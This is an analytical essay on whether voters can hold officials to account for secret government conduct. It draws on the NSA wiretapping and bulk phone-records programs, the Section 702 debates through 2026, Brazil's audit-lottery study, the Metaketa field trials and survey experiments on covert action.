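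Bush had beaten John Kerry by 2.4 percentage points, or about 3 million votes. He won Ohio by about 119,000, and Kerry would have become president if some 60,000 Bush voters there had switched. Nobody can say whether publishing the story would have changed that many votes, or which candidate it would have helped. The political scientist Nyhan argued in December 2005 that the conditions for a scandal were much better than a year earlier, because Democrats had become less afraid to question Bush's policies on terrorism. In October 2004 the story might even have helped Bush by keeping the campaign on his strongest subject.

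A former official told the Times, in a passage quoted by Consortium News, that some NSA staff feared an investigation by Congress or prosecutors if Kerry won. They had reason to, because a new president would have learned of the program even if voters had not, much as Churchill learned what Attlee had spent on the British bomb. This is a real form of electoral pressure, but it depends on the new president objecting, and voters cannot choose a candidate on that basis when they don't know the program exists.

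### What voters heard and how they reacted

Bush confirmed on 17 December 2005 that the NSA was intercepting the international communications of people with known links to al-Qaeda. His officials called this part of the program the Terrorist Surveillance Program, a name that sounded as if it covered the whole, and did not mention the bulk collection of metadata. The Times soon reported that the NSA had gained access to much larger streams of communications than the president had admitted, according to AP (2005). The government acknowledged the bulk collection in December 2013, in a statement reposted by The Black Vault. Bush's confirmation was thus a selective disclosure of the part of the program that was easiest to defend.

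Pollsters asked about the part he had confirmed. In January 2006 the answers depended on the wording of the question.

| Poll | What the question asked, in substance | Support for the program | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-Ipsos, 3–5 January | Whether the government should need a warrant to monitor communications between Americans and suspected terrorists | 42% | 56% |
| Gallup, 6–8 January | Whether the administration was right or wrong to wiretap calls between Americans and suspected terrorists abroad without a court order | 50% | 46% |
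| Gallup, 20–22 January | The same | 46% | 51% |
| Times/CBS, 20–25 January | Whether people approved of wiretaps without warrants, which Bush said were necessary to reduce the threat of terrorism | 53% | 46% |
| Times/CBS, 20–25 January | The same, without Bush's reason | 46% | 50% |

The two Times/CBS questions are the most informative because the same pollsters asked them in the same week. Adding Bush's reason raised approval by seven points and turned a narrow majority from disapproval to approval. People who change their answer this easily have probably not made up their minds. The AP-Ipsos and Gallup questions also described calls to suspected terrorists, so they did not measure opinion about the NSA's collection of ordinary people's phone records.

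With opinion so evenly divided, the administration had little reason to fear an electoral penalty for exposure. In January 2006 Karl Rove, Bush's chief political adviser, defended the surveillance in a speech to Republican officials and used it to contrast the party with Democrats. That November the Democrats gained about 30 seats in the House and six in the Senate, and took control of both. The Iraq war, corruption scandals in Congress and Bush's general unpopularity are enough to explain a defeat on that scale. Some voters surely held the wiretapping against Republicans, but others may have supported them because of it, and the result doesn't show which group was larger. Bush himself was not on the ballot and could not run again.

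### Can the press stand in for official disclosure?

The best argument that press disclosure can bring accountability without a change of government is that the Times article started a public debate, which no one with official access had done, even after seventeen congressional briefings. The special court's other judges first learned of the program in January 2006, and the Justice Department published a legal defence of it the same month. According to the inspectors general, outside events, including press coverage, were the main reason officials asked the court in May 2006 to approve the bulk collection of phone records, which until then had rested on the president's authority alone.

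But the editors had to rely on the officials whose conduct they were reporting. They could not test the claim that publication would cost lives, and the government had hardly tested the program's value. Cheney had warned Comey in March 2004 that refusing to approve the program would risk "thousands" of lives. The FBI did not study the program's leads statistically until early 2006, when it found that 1.2 percent of a sample had made a significant contribution, meaning that they had helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. A second study, covering leads from August 2004 to January 2006, found none that had done so. Mueller replied that he would not dismiss a program because of its percentage of hits, which is fair, since one lead could prevent an attack. Still, the officials who pressed the Times to stay silent in 2004 did not have good evidence of how valuable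 the program was.

A newspaper also gives voters a less reliable account than a government could. Risen and Lichtblau dated Bush's order to 2002, a year late, and did not describe the bulk collection of phone records. An internal NSA memorandum, *CI-030-05 Close Out* (2005), described the article as a mix of accurate and inaccurate information. The agency could have corrected the errors, but only by revealing more. These limits are ordinary in reporting on a secret, and the reporters, who won a Pulitzer Prize for their work, are not to blame for them.

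Timing is a more serious problem. An official who must publish by a fixed date before an election cannot wait until after it, but the Times could and did. Voters could not hold Keller to account for that choice, and they did not get a clear answer about whether he had made it until twenty-one months after the election. The press raises q, the chance of exposure before the vote in the earlier arithmetic, but officials can lower it again by persuading a few editors. A free press is therefore a valuable backup for official disclosure, but too uncertain to replace it.

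### Did Congress give the public's consent in 2008?

The last of Bush's authorizations expired in February 2007, after the special court had approved versions of all the main activities. A judge of that court soon rejected the government's broad approach to monitoring foreign phone numbers and email addresses, and the administration asked Congress for new powers. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and then the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008. The House had approved the act by 293 to 129 and the Senate by 69 to 28. It allowed the NSA to intercept communications inside the United States without a separate court order for each target, provided the targets were foreigners whom it reasonably believed to be abroad. The inspectors general judged this power broader than the surveillance Bush had acknowledged in 2005. The act also protected phone companies from lawsuits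 over their help with the program.

Barack Obama, who had secured the Democratic nomination in June, voted for the act, although his campaign had promised that he would support a filibuster of any bill that gave the companies immunity. He explained that he had tried to remove the immunity and that, even with it, the bill was an improvement and the country needed the surveillance. Thousands of his supporters joined a protest group on his campaign website. Up to a point, accountability worked as it is meant to, since Obama cast a public vote, explained it and heard the objections before the election.

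Those who see the act as public consent can say that elected representatives debated the main question openly, with the president's party in the minority, and that voters could punish them four months later. The debate was also close to Thompson's second-order publicity, because people could discuss the rules for surveillance without knowing the targets. Congress had much better information than in 2001, and many members who disliked Bush still voted for the law.

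Yet voters who opposed the act had no obvious candidate to choose. John McCain, the Republican nominee, missed the vote but supported the bill, so both major candidates agreed on it, as both British parties had on Chevaline. Obama's victory in November cannot count as approval of the law, because the law would have been equally safe if he had lost.

Congress also passed the act before it had the facts about the program. The act ordered a review by the inspectors general, who delivered it exactly a year after Bush signed the act and eight months after the 2008 election. In July 2009 the Justice Department was still withholding the legal opinions behind the program, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). Gonzales publicly admitted in 2007 that Bush had authorized intelligence activities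 besides the wiretapping, but he did not say what they were.

The act is therefore reasonable evidence that Congress, and perhaps much of the public, accepted less court supervision of the monitoring of foreigners' communications. It is poor evidence that they accepted what Bush had done in secret from 2001, because a legislator could want a lawful program in the future and still think the president had broken the law. It cannot count as consent to the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the NSA was continuing under secret court orders and which the act did not mention.

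## Bulk phone records: four elections before the leak, and what voters did after it

Congress left phone records out of its 2008 debate, but the NSA was obtaining them under another law, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The text of Section 215 was public, and it allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. But from May 2006 the special surveillance court accepted a secret interpretation that treated the records of almost every phone call in the country as relevant. Americans voted in four national elections between then and June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the program.

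### How every call became relevant

The NSA had collected phone records in bulk since 2001 as part of Stellar Wind, on the president's authority alone. In March 2006 Congress renewed Section 215 and required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Two months later the government asked the court to approve the bulk collection under this section. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the government argued that terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others and that nobody could know in advance which records a search for a suspect's contacts would need. It concluded that all the records were relevant because the NSA needed all of them.

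The government's lawyers admitted that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. The government's argument would also make everyone's bank records relevant if someone invented a useful way to search them in bulk. The board, a bipartisan agency within the executive branch, called this reading of "relevant" circular and unlimited in scope. The program also fit poorly with the rest of the section. The records had no link to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, the phone companies had to hand over new records every day, and the law authorized only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain anything.

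Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006, one day after the date on the government's legal memorandum. In a ten-page order, he set rules for handling the records but did not explain why Section 215 allowed the NSA to have them. The court renewed its approval about every ninety days, but none of its judges explained the legal reasoning in an opinion until August 2013, after the leak. The government had asked to trace contacts through three steps. If each phone number is linked by calls to 100 others, one suspect's number leads to 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third.

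A secret interpretation of a public law does a different kind of damage from a secret operation, because it hides what the law allows. Suppose a law lets the police search a house with a judge's approval. Citizens can support that law without knowing which house the police will search. But if officials have secretly persuaded a judge that "a house" can mean every house in the city, citizens no longer know what they are supporting. Thompson's second-order publicity depends on this difference, because public debate about rules is useful only if the rules mean roughly what they appear to mean. Voters are also unlikely to suspect a secret interpretation, because those who look up the statute find an answer and have no reason to keep looking.

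Officials could fairly reply that in this case publishing the interpretation would have given away the operation. If the government had announced that Section 215 covered everyone's phone records, terrorists might have stopped using phones. But the NSA kept collecting the records for more than two years after the leak, so officials evidently did not think publicity had made the program useless.

### What voters could have known

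| Election | What the government was doing | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | Collecting phone records with the court's approval | A disputed newspaper report of a database of calls |
| November 2008 | The same, while breaking the court's rules every day | Little more, though Obama had criticized Bush's surveillance |
| November 2010 | The same, after the court had learned of the violations | That Congress had extended Section 215 for a year |
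| November 2012 | The same, under a further four-year extension | That two senators said the law had a secret meaning |

Voters in 2006 had a better chance of learning about the program than its later secrecy suggests. On 11 May, USA Today reported that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls with records from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Verizon and BellSouth disputed their part in it, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two companies had contracts with the agency. The report was largely correct, but readers could not rely on it. They also could not have known that, less than two weeks after it appeared, a court approved the collection under a law their representatives had just renewed.

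The 2008 election shows how secrecy can mislead voters choosing between candidates. As a senator, Obama had co-sponsored a bill that would have required the government to link the records it sought to suspected foreign agents or people connected with them. A voter who opposed bulk collection could reasonably have seen this as a reason to choose him. As president, he continued the program. He may have had good reasons, based on secret briefings he had not received as a candidate, but he could not explain them to voters who had relied on his record.

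Voters could hardly have known that the NSA was breaking the court's rules for the program, because the judges who wrote those rules did not know until January 2009. That month the Justice Department told the court that an NSA computer system was automatically comparing incoming phone records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard of reasonable suspicion. This had gone on since the court first approved the program, through two elections. The NSA said it had thought the restrictions applied only to records already in its archive, an explanation that Judge Reggie Walton said "strains credulity". The board found no evidence of deliberate misuse and blamed the program's size and technical complexity.

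Congress extended Section 215 in February 2010 and again in May 2011. Before the first vote, any member could read a five-page description of the program in a secure room. Members could not copy it or take their notes away, and their personal staff could not get the clearance to help. The description disclosed that the orders covered "substantially all" the calls handled by certain companies, but it contained no legal analysis. In 2011 the Senate Intelligence Committee offered a similar paper to all senators, but its House counterpart did not offer it to all representatives. Representatives first elected in November 2010 therefore had no chance to read either paper before voting on a four-year extension, although the members they replaced could have read the first.

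After the leak, the administration argued that Congress had endorsed the program by extending the law when its members had access to this information. The board rejected the argument, partly because accepting it would let a secret court and a poorly informed legislature change a law's meaning without the public's knowledge. This is the stronger objection for electoral accountability, because a voter in 2012 could look up how a senator had voted on Section 215 but could not tell that the vote concerned the bulk collection of phone records.

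### Two senators' warnings

Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, both Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew the secret interpretation and objected to it. On 26 May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of it, in a speech his office published as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011). He said it was almost as if there were two Patriot Acts, and that many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered. He accepted that the government needed secret operations, but said voters had a right to know how their government interpreted the law.

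Wyden also answered the argument that publishing an interpretation would help the country's enemies. He said that hiding the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act from the KGB would have been useful in 1978, so by that logic every surveillance law should be secret. He and Udall had proposed an amendment that would have required the attorney general to publish the official interpretation without describing any particular program. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011), they withdrew it the same day, after Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, promised a hearing and the majority leader agreed to seek a later vote if they were not satisfied. The Senate passed the extension 72 to 23. That September, according to Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011), the two senators warned the attorney general that Americans would "eventually and inevitably"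 learn about the gap between the public and official meanings.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, so Wyden could have described the program there. But the Senate could have expelled him or, more probably, removed him from the committee, and he would then have learned nothing more about the agencies' work. He and Udall instead said as much as they thought they could. Infowarrior's *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, a repost of a news article from that May, reports that Udall warned of unfettered access to bulk data such as "a cellphone company's phone records". In the same article, someone at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) guessed correctly that the secret was some kind of bulk collection. The Justice Department would only refer to earlier testimony in which an official had given much narrower examples, such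 as hotel and car-rental records.

The warnings made the secret shallower for people who followed surveillance closely. They helped ordinary voters much less, since those voters had to decide whether to believe two senators who could not reveal their evidence. Neither senator was on the ballot in 2012, and Mitt Romney, the Republican nominee for president, did not make an issue of the Patriot Act. A voter persuaded by the warnings would have had no obvious candidate to support.

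### Clapper's answer

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, four months after Obama's re-election, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, he added that it did not do so "wittingly". His answer was false. Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier, and Clapper's office later declined an invitation to correct the answer.

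After the leak, Clapper told a television interviewer that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He then wrote to Feinstein that the answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had not thought of Section 215. These explanations conflict, since he could not have shaded an answer to protect a program he had forgotten. He could have declined to discuss the subject in public, but Wyden's question was so specific that only a denial could keep listeners from inferring that there was a secret.

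Voters could not remove Clapper because his office was appointed, and Obama kept him in it until January 2017. Obama could not run again, so voters could not vote him out for that decision either. Snowden later called Clapper's answer his breaking point, although he had first contacted journalists months earlier.

### What people thought once they knew

The Guardian published the first article on 5 June 2013, based on a secret court order that Snowden had copied. The order required Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls (Landau and Lubin 2020). Pollsters were asking about the program within days.

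| Poll | What the question asked, in substance | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew and The Washington Post, 6–9 June 2013 | Whether tracking millions of Americans' calls under secret court orders was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism | 56% | 41% |
| CBS News, 9–10 June 2013 | Whether people approved of the government collecting ordinary Americans' phone records | 38% | 58% |
| Gallup, 10–11 June 2013 | Whether people approved of a program that compiled phone and internet records to investigate terrorism | 37% | 53% |
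| Pew, July 2013 | Whether people approved of collecting phone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts | 50% | 44% |
| Pew and USA Today, January 2014 | The same | 40% | 53% |

The results of the June polls differ almost as much as those of the 2006 wiretapping polls did. The Pew and Post question mentioned court orders, which may have reassured people, whereas the CBS question mentioned ordinary Americans. The last two polls are more informative because they used the same question six months apart. Approval fell ten points as more disclosures appeared, so people were not indifferent, and many may have been reacting to what they had learned.

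Their reactions also depended on who was president. In January 2006, with Bush in office, 37 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans told the same pollsters that the NSA's warrantless monitoring was acceptable. In June 2013, with Obama in office, 64 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans found the phone program acceptable. The questions described different programs, and the later program had a court's approval, which could account for some of the Democrats' change but doesn't easily explain why Republicans became less accepting. If many people forgive surveillance by their own party's president, the electoral penalty r will be small, because most of the voters readiest to punish the president would not have supported him anyway.

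### Congress, the board and the court

On 24 July 2013, seven weeks after the first article, the House voted on an amendment to a defence spending bill that would have cut off money for the bulk collection. Its sponsors were Justin Amash, a conservative Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, both from Michigan. It failed by 205 votes to 217, and would have passed if seven members had switched sides. Its supporters were 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats, while the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader both voted against it. For the first time, voters had a public record of where nearly every representative stood on the program, but they could not infer a member's position from party because both parties had split.

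Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency in 2007, but it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the leak. After the leak, thirteen senators asked the board to investigate so that the public and Congress could have "a long overdue debate". In January 2014 the board reported that the program had shown only minimal value. It could not identify any threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

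The finding answers part of Sagar's worry that outsiders cannot judge secret programs. The previous summer, the NSA's director had told Congress that the agency's surveillance programs had helped disrupt more than fifty potential terrorist events. Ordinary voters could not check this claim, but the board's five members had the clearances to do so, and they published their conclusions about the phone program. Two of them, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Cook, dissented in part, writing separate statements that rejected the majority's view that the program was illegal and had to end.

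The leak also made it possible to challenge the program in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a case against the 2008 surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. The ACLU sued in June, immediately after Snowden's disclosure. It was a Verizon customer, so the published order gave it the kind of evidence the earlier plaintiffs had lacked. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the ACLU in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (Lynch, 2015). The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* explains that the court held that the ACLU could sue and that the government had not shown that the records were relevant.

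The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating what to do. In a separate opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, Judge Sack noted that Congress could in effect overrule the decision, since it rested on a statute and not on the Constitution. The ruling therefore left the final choice to elected representatives, who now had to make it in public.

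Congress passed the USA Freedom Act by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate, and Obama signed it on 2 June 2015. Under the act, phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could obtain only those linked to a specific search term that the surveillance court had approved. The act also required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, or at least summaries of them, which was close to what Wyden and Udall had wanted in 2011. The expiry date of the program's legal authority helped the bill a great deal. Supporters of bulk collection had blocked an earlier version in the Senate in November 2014, when the program could continue without a new law, but by June 2015 it would have ended if Congress had done nothing.

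Technology companies had a commercial reason to respond, because many of their customers lived abroad and could not vote in American elections but could switch to competitors. Google encrypted the traffic between its data centres, and in 2014 Apple began to encrypt iPhones in a way that the company itself could not undo. These changes made some kinds of surveillance harder whatever Congress decided, but they did not protect phone companies' call records.

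### Few signs of a verdict at the polls

The midterm elections of November 2014 were the first national vote after the leak. Udall, one of the two senators who had tried to warn the public, lost his seat in Colorado to Cory Gardner by about two percentage points. Gardner had voted for the Amash amendment, so a Colorado voter who wanted to end bulk collection could reasonably have chosen either man. Republicans also gained nine Senate seats that year, and Udall had built much of his campaign around abortion and contraception. His defeat therefore does not show that voters supported surveillance.

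Amash had faced a more direct test in the Republican primary that August, when a business-backed challenger broadcast an advertisement calling him al-Qaeda's best friend in Congress. Amash won by about 14 points. The contest was also about his spending votes and his quarrels with party leaders, so the result doesn't prove that voters rewarded his opposition to the program. It does suggest that a representative could lead the fight against the program, be attacked for his record on terrorism, and still win a Republican primary.

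Germany voted much sooner, on 22 September 2013, after a summer of reports about American surveillance of German communications. The Social Democrats accused Chancellor Angela Merkel of failing to protect citizens. But her government pointed out that Frank-Walter Steinmeier, by then the Social Democrats' leader in parliament, had approved cooperation between German intelligence and the NSA in 2002. In August, Merkel's aide for intelligence declared the matter settled.

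Merkel's party and its Bavarian ally won 41.5 percent of the vote, nearly eight points more than in 2009. The Pirate Party, which campaigned on digital privacy, won 2.2 percent. The Free Democrats, whose justice minister was among the government's strongest critics of surveillance, lost all their seats in parliament. The party's wider unpopularity easily explains that loss, and Germany's healthy economy may explain Merkel's gains. Still, the people who cared most about surveillance were clearly too few to decide the result. The report that the NSA had apparently targeted Merkel's own phone came out in October, a month after the election.

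### Section 702 and the 2026 midterms

Snowden's documents also described surveillance under Section 702, the part of the 2008 act that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications inside the United States. The collection also picks up Americans who call or write to those foreigners, and critics want the government to get a warrant before searching it for Americans. Congress renewed the section in January 2018 and again in April 2024, when a House amendment to require warrants failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

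The law came up again in April 2026. House leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the law for a few days, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). That bill stalled in the Senate. The House passed a second short extension by 261 to 111, according to Michigan Public (2026), and that extension ran out in June.

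On 11 June the House rejected another extension of Section 702. Nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted against it, and the law lapsed the next day, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Some of the Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Many Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, a housing official whom Trump had chosen as acting head of the intelligence agencies. *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine* (Sledge, 2026) reported that his appointment turned even centrist Democrats against the extension. Democratic leaders said they could support renewal under a suitable permanent director, so the Democrats' votes were partly a judgment on who would use the power.

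The surveillance continued. The special court approves the program for a year at a time, and its March 2026 approval allows collection until 17 March 2027. No court has yet tested the theory that this approval is enough without the statute. Roll Call found that by July the urgency had faded in Congress and members had turned to other business. An expiry date had forced Congress to make a decision in 2015, but it did not in 2026, because the program could run past the election even if Congress did nothing.

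Section 702 seems to have had little influence on the midterm campaign, but the results may strongly affect the law's future. In June, *Reclaiming the Majority Is One Way to End Warrantless Surveillance* (Baratta, 2026) reported that winning either chamber could give Democrats enough leverage to force votes on privacy reform, and they went on to win both. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, then urged Congress to renew the law before the new members took their seats, predicting "a very different 702" if it waited (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA also asked Congress in November to restore the law. As of 18 November, its supporters had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702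 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that privacy advocates say Himes and his Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, are spurning the will of the voters. This claims too much, since the president's party usually loses seats at midterms and most people who voted for a Democrat were probably not thinking about warrants. But the advocates' objection to the timing is sound, because members who are retiring or have just lost their seats can vote on the defence bill without facing re-election, so V in the earlier inequality is zero for them. If the vote were held in January, it would at least be cast by members who have to face the voters again.

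### Who ended the phone program

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns against secret law, credits Snowden's disclosure with triggering public outcry and legal reform. The order of events supports this, since the lawsuit, the board's investigation, the court's first explanation of its reasoning and the House vote all came after the leak and because of it. But voters did not remove anyone for running the program, and polls never showed overwhelming opposition to it. A sceptic could conclude that judges and legislators ended bulk collection and that voters played little part.

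The Senate's behaviour suggests that voters mattered more than this. Senators could read the secret description of the program in 2011, and 72 of them voted to extend Section 215 without changing it. Four years later, 67 senators voted to end the bulk collection. Some had never read the description, the membership had changed, and the board and the appeals court had since found the program unlawful. But senators had been able to learn all along that the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's phone records, whereas their constituents did not know this in 2011. Legislators can worry about losing an election even if they haven't seen a colleague lose one.

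The government lost fairly little by this concession, however. The program had produced little, and the NSA gave up even the narrower replacement in 2019. Public knowledge was enough to end bulk collection of phone records, which few officials could show they needed. It has not yet led to a warrant requirement for Section 702, which officials consider far more valuable and were determined to keep. Congress renewed Section 702 twice after Snowden had made it famous.

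## What voters do when hidden conduct is exposed

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records without any member clearly losing a seat over it. A single election rarely shows how many votes an official lost because of an exposure, because too many other things change at the same time. To measure that loss, researchers need to compare many officials whose hidden conduct came out before a vote with many similar officials whose conduct stayed hidden until afterward. No country has enough secret weapons or surveillance programs for this comparison. But Brazil has about 5,500 municipalities, and in 2003 its federal government began choosing some of them by lottery for an audit.

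### Brazil's audit lottery

Officials held the draw alongside the national lottery and invited the press and political parties to watch. Ten to fifteen federal auditors then spent about ten days in each municipality, checking how it had used federal money since 2001. The government posted a summary of the findings online and gave it to the media. In São Francisco do Conde, for example, the auditors found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

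Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the lottery to measure how exposure affects a mayor's chances of re-election. Chance alone decided whether a town's audit report came out before or after the municipal elections of October 2004. Mayors with the same number of violations therefore differed mainly in whether voters could learn about the violations in time. A comparison of corrupt and honest mayors would have been less reliable because the two groups may differ in many other ways, such as how poor their towns are or whether they spend stolen money on campaigning. The study covered 373 first-term mayors who could run again, 205 audited before the vote and 168 after it. For each one, Ferraz and Finan counted the cases of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated prices.

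Among the mayors audited after the election, about 40 percent won re-election, more or less regardless of what the auditors later found. Corruption that stayed hidden seems to have cost them nothing. Among those audited beforehand, about 53 percent of the mayors with clean reports won, compared with about 20 percent of those with three violations. The preferred estimate, which adjusts for differences between the municipalities, implies these effects:

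| Violations in the report | Change in the chance of re-election from publishing before the vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | +6.8 percentage points |
| 1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −7.2 |
| 3 | −14.2 |

Voters apparently assumed that an ordinary mayor had committed about one violation. They punished mayors who had committed more and may have rewarded those who had committed fewer. In the earlier deterrence inequality, r would be about 0.07 for two violations and 0.14 for three.

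These figures are less certain than they look in the table. Publishing the reports before the vote lowered mayors' re-election rate by 3.6 points on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The preferred estimate excludes eleven municipalities with more than five violations, and even then its main result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Including them reduces the estimated penalty for each extra violation from 7 points to 3.8, which is no longer significant. The direction of the effect is believable, particularly since re-election rates hardly varied with corruption when voters had not seen the reports. However, its size could be quite different from the estimate.

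The effect was larger where people could hear about the audits on local radio. About 27 percent of the municipalities had an AM station. In a municipality with one station, publishing a report with three violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about 16 percentage points, compared with less than 4 points in a municipality with none. Where there was a station, a clean report raised the mayor's chance by 17 points. Radio stations were not assigned at random, so municipalities that had one may have differed in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, income, population density and political competition.

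Rival candidates also spread the news. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger showed the audit findings on a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes. The mayor blamed the auditors. This fits the earlier argument that inattentive voters depend on rivals and reporters to inform them. Here, the rivals and reporters had an official document to quote.

### Six trials that found no effect

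A much larger project, a coordinated set of field experiments called the Metaketa trials, reached a more discouraging result (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019, *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*). The teams completed six of the seven planned trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The seventh, in India, did not go ahead. The teams registered their joint analysis before they began and promised to publish it whatever they found. This matters because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, which can make information campaigns look more powerful than they are.

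In each trial, researchers gave randomly chosen voters accurate information about an incumbent within two months of an election, by flyer, text message or video. The information ranged from attendance in the legislature to irregular municipal spending. Most teams first asked voters what they believed, so they could separate those who found the facts better than expected from those who found them worse. The combined analysis included 24,007 observations.

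Good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points and bad news also raised it, by 0.4, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for bad news ran from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5. Across 18,886 variations of the analysis, bad news had a significant effect on vote choice in only 0.6 percent.

Voters' prior beliefs about politicians were almost unrelated to how those politicians had performed, so voters had plenty to learn. Yet the information did not noticeably change their views of the incumbents' honesty or effort. In some of the trials, many people seem not to have understood it. The campaigns therefore failed before voters had to decide whether poor conduct was a good enough reason to vote against someone.

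### Can both results be right?

The two results are closer than they appear, partly because Ferraz and Finan mainly measured whether a mayor won, while the Metaketa trials measured how individuals voted. A small shift in votes can decide a close race. In the Brazilian elections, each additional violation cut the incumbent's margin by 3.4 points, which would happen if fewer than two voters in a hundred switched to the main rival. The trials could reliably detect only changes that affected about five voters in a hundred or more. They are good evidence against a large average effect from flyers and text messages, but they can't rule out one as small as the Brazilian shift.

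Media reach probably explains more of the remaining difference than anything else. A person who reads a flyer at home doesn't know whether the neighbours have seen it, and the local challenger may not know that it exists. A radio report reaches voters and candidates at the same time, and the candidates have to respond. Three of the Metaketa teams also gave voters information in public settings, where good news significantly raised support for incumbents. But one trial produced most of that increase, and bad news still had no effect.

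The source of the information may matter too. Brazilian voters got theirs from federal auditors with no obvious stake in the local election, while many people in the trials got a leaflet from researchers or a local organization they might never have heard of. This explanation is plausible but has little direct support, since Dunning and colleagues found no sign that the information had more effect on people who trusted its source.

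Prior beliefs clearly mattered in Ferraz and Finan's study. The average effect there was also close to zero, and a penalty appeared only when they separated mild reports from severe ones. But prior beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, because the Metaketa teams made a similar separation and still found no effect. Timing is a weaker explanation. Opponents had more than a year to use some of the Brazilian reports, but reports published just before the election had much the same effect.

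When a national secret is exposed, the coverage usually resembles the radio reports more than the flyers. The stories about Bush's wiretapping and the phone records led the news for weeks, and rival politicians had to take a position. The Metaketa result is therefore a poor guide to how voters react to a major leak. It is more relevant to quieter disclosures, such as an inspector general's report that an agency posts on its website and few people read.

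### Secrecy matters less than success

Corruption is wrong whether or not it is secret, so the Brazilian audits cannot show whether voters object to secrecy itself. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) tested this with three survey experiments on covert action, meaning operations abroad that a government hides and does not intend to acknowledge. In each experiment, run online in November 2018, about 1,000 American adults read about an imaginary crisis, such as a dictator torturing opponents while rebels tried to overthrow him. All of them read that the US government decided to help the rebels. Some, chosen at random, read that it told the American public, and the rest read that it kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated the decision on a seven-point scale, then read that the operation had succeeded or failed, also assigned at random, and rated the decision again.

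| What the experiment varied besides secrecy and success | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterward | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the government sent troops, or money and weapons | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| Whether most of the public opposed the operation | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| Whether the government sent troops, or money and weapons; secrecy brought no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

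Respondents disliked secrecy, but once they knew an operation's outcome, they cared much more about whether it had succeeded than whether it had been secret. In the first experiment, they rated a secret operation that worked about one point higher than an open one that failed. Myrick found a similar pattern in a fourth sample that received all the information at once, so the order of the questions does not explain the result.

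Her second experiment is the most troubling for democratic accountability. Some respondents read that more than 80 percent of the public opposed interfering in the country and that the government had gone ahead anyway. This lowered approval by about 0.3 points, but secrecy did no more additional damage to approval than it did when respondents had no information about public opinion. This is surprising because secrecy would seem worse when officials use it to avoid public opposition. The third experiment is more encouraging for supporters of openness. Respondents penalized secrecy more heavily when military experts had said it would make no difference to the outcome, which suggests that many people tolerate secrecy because they assume it is useful.

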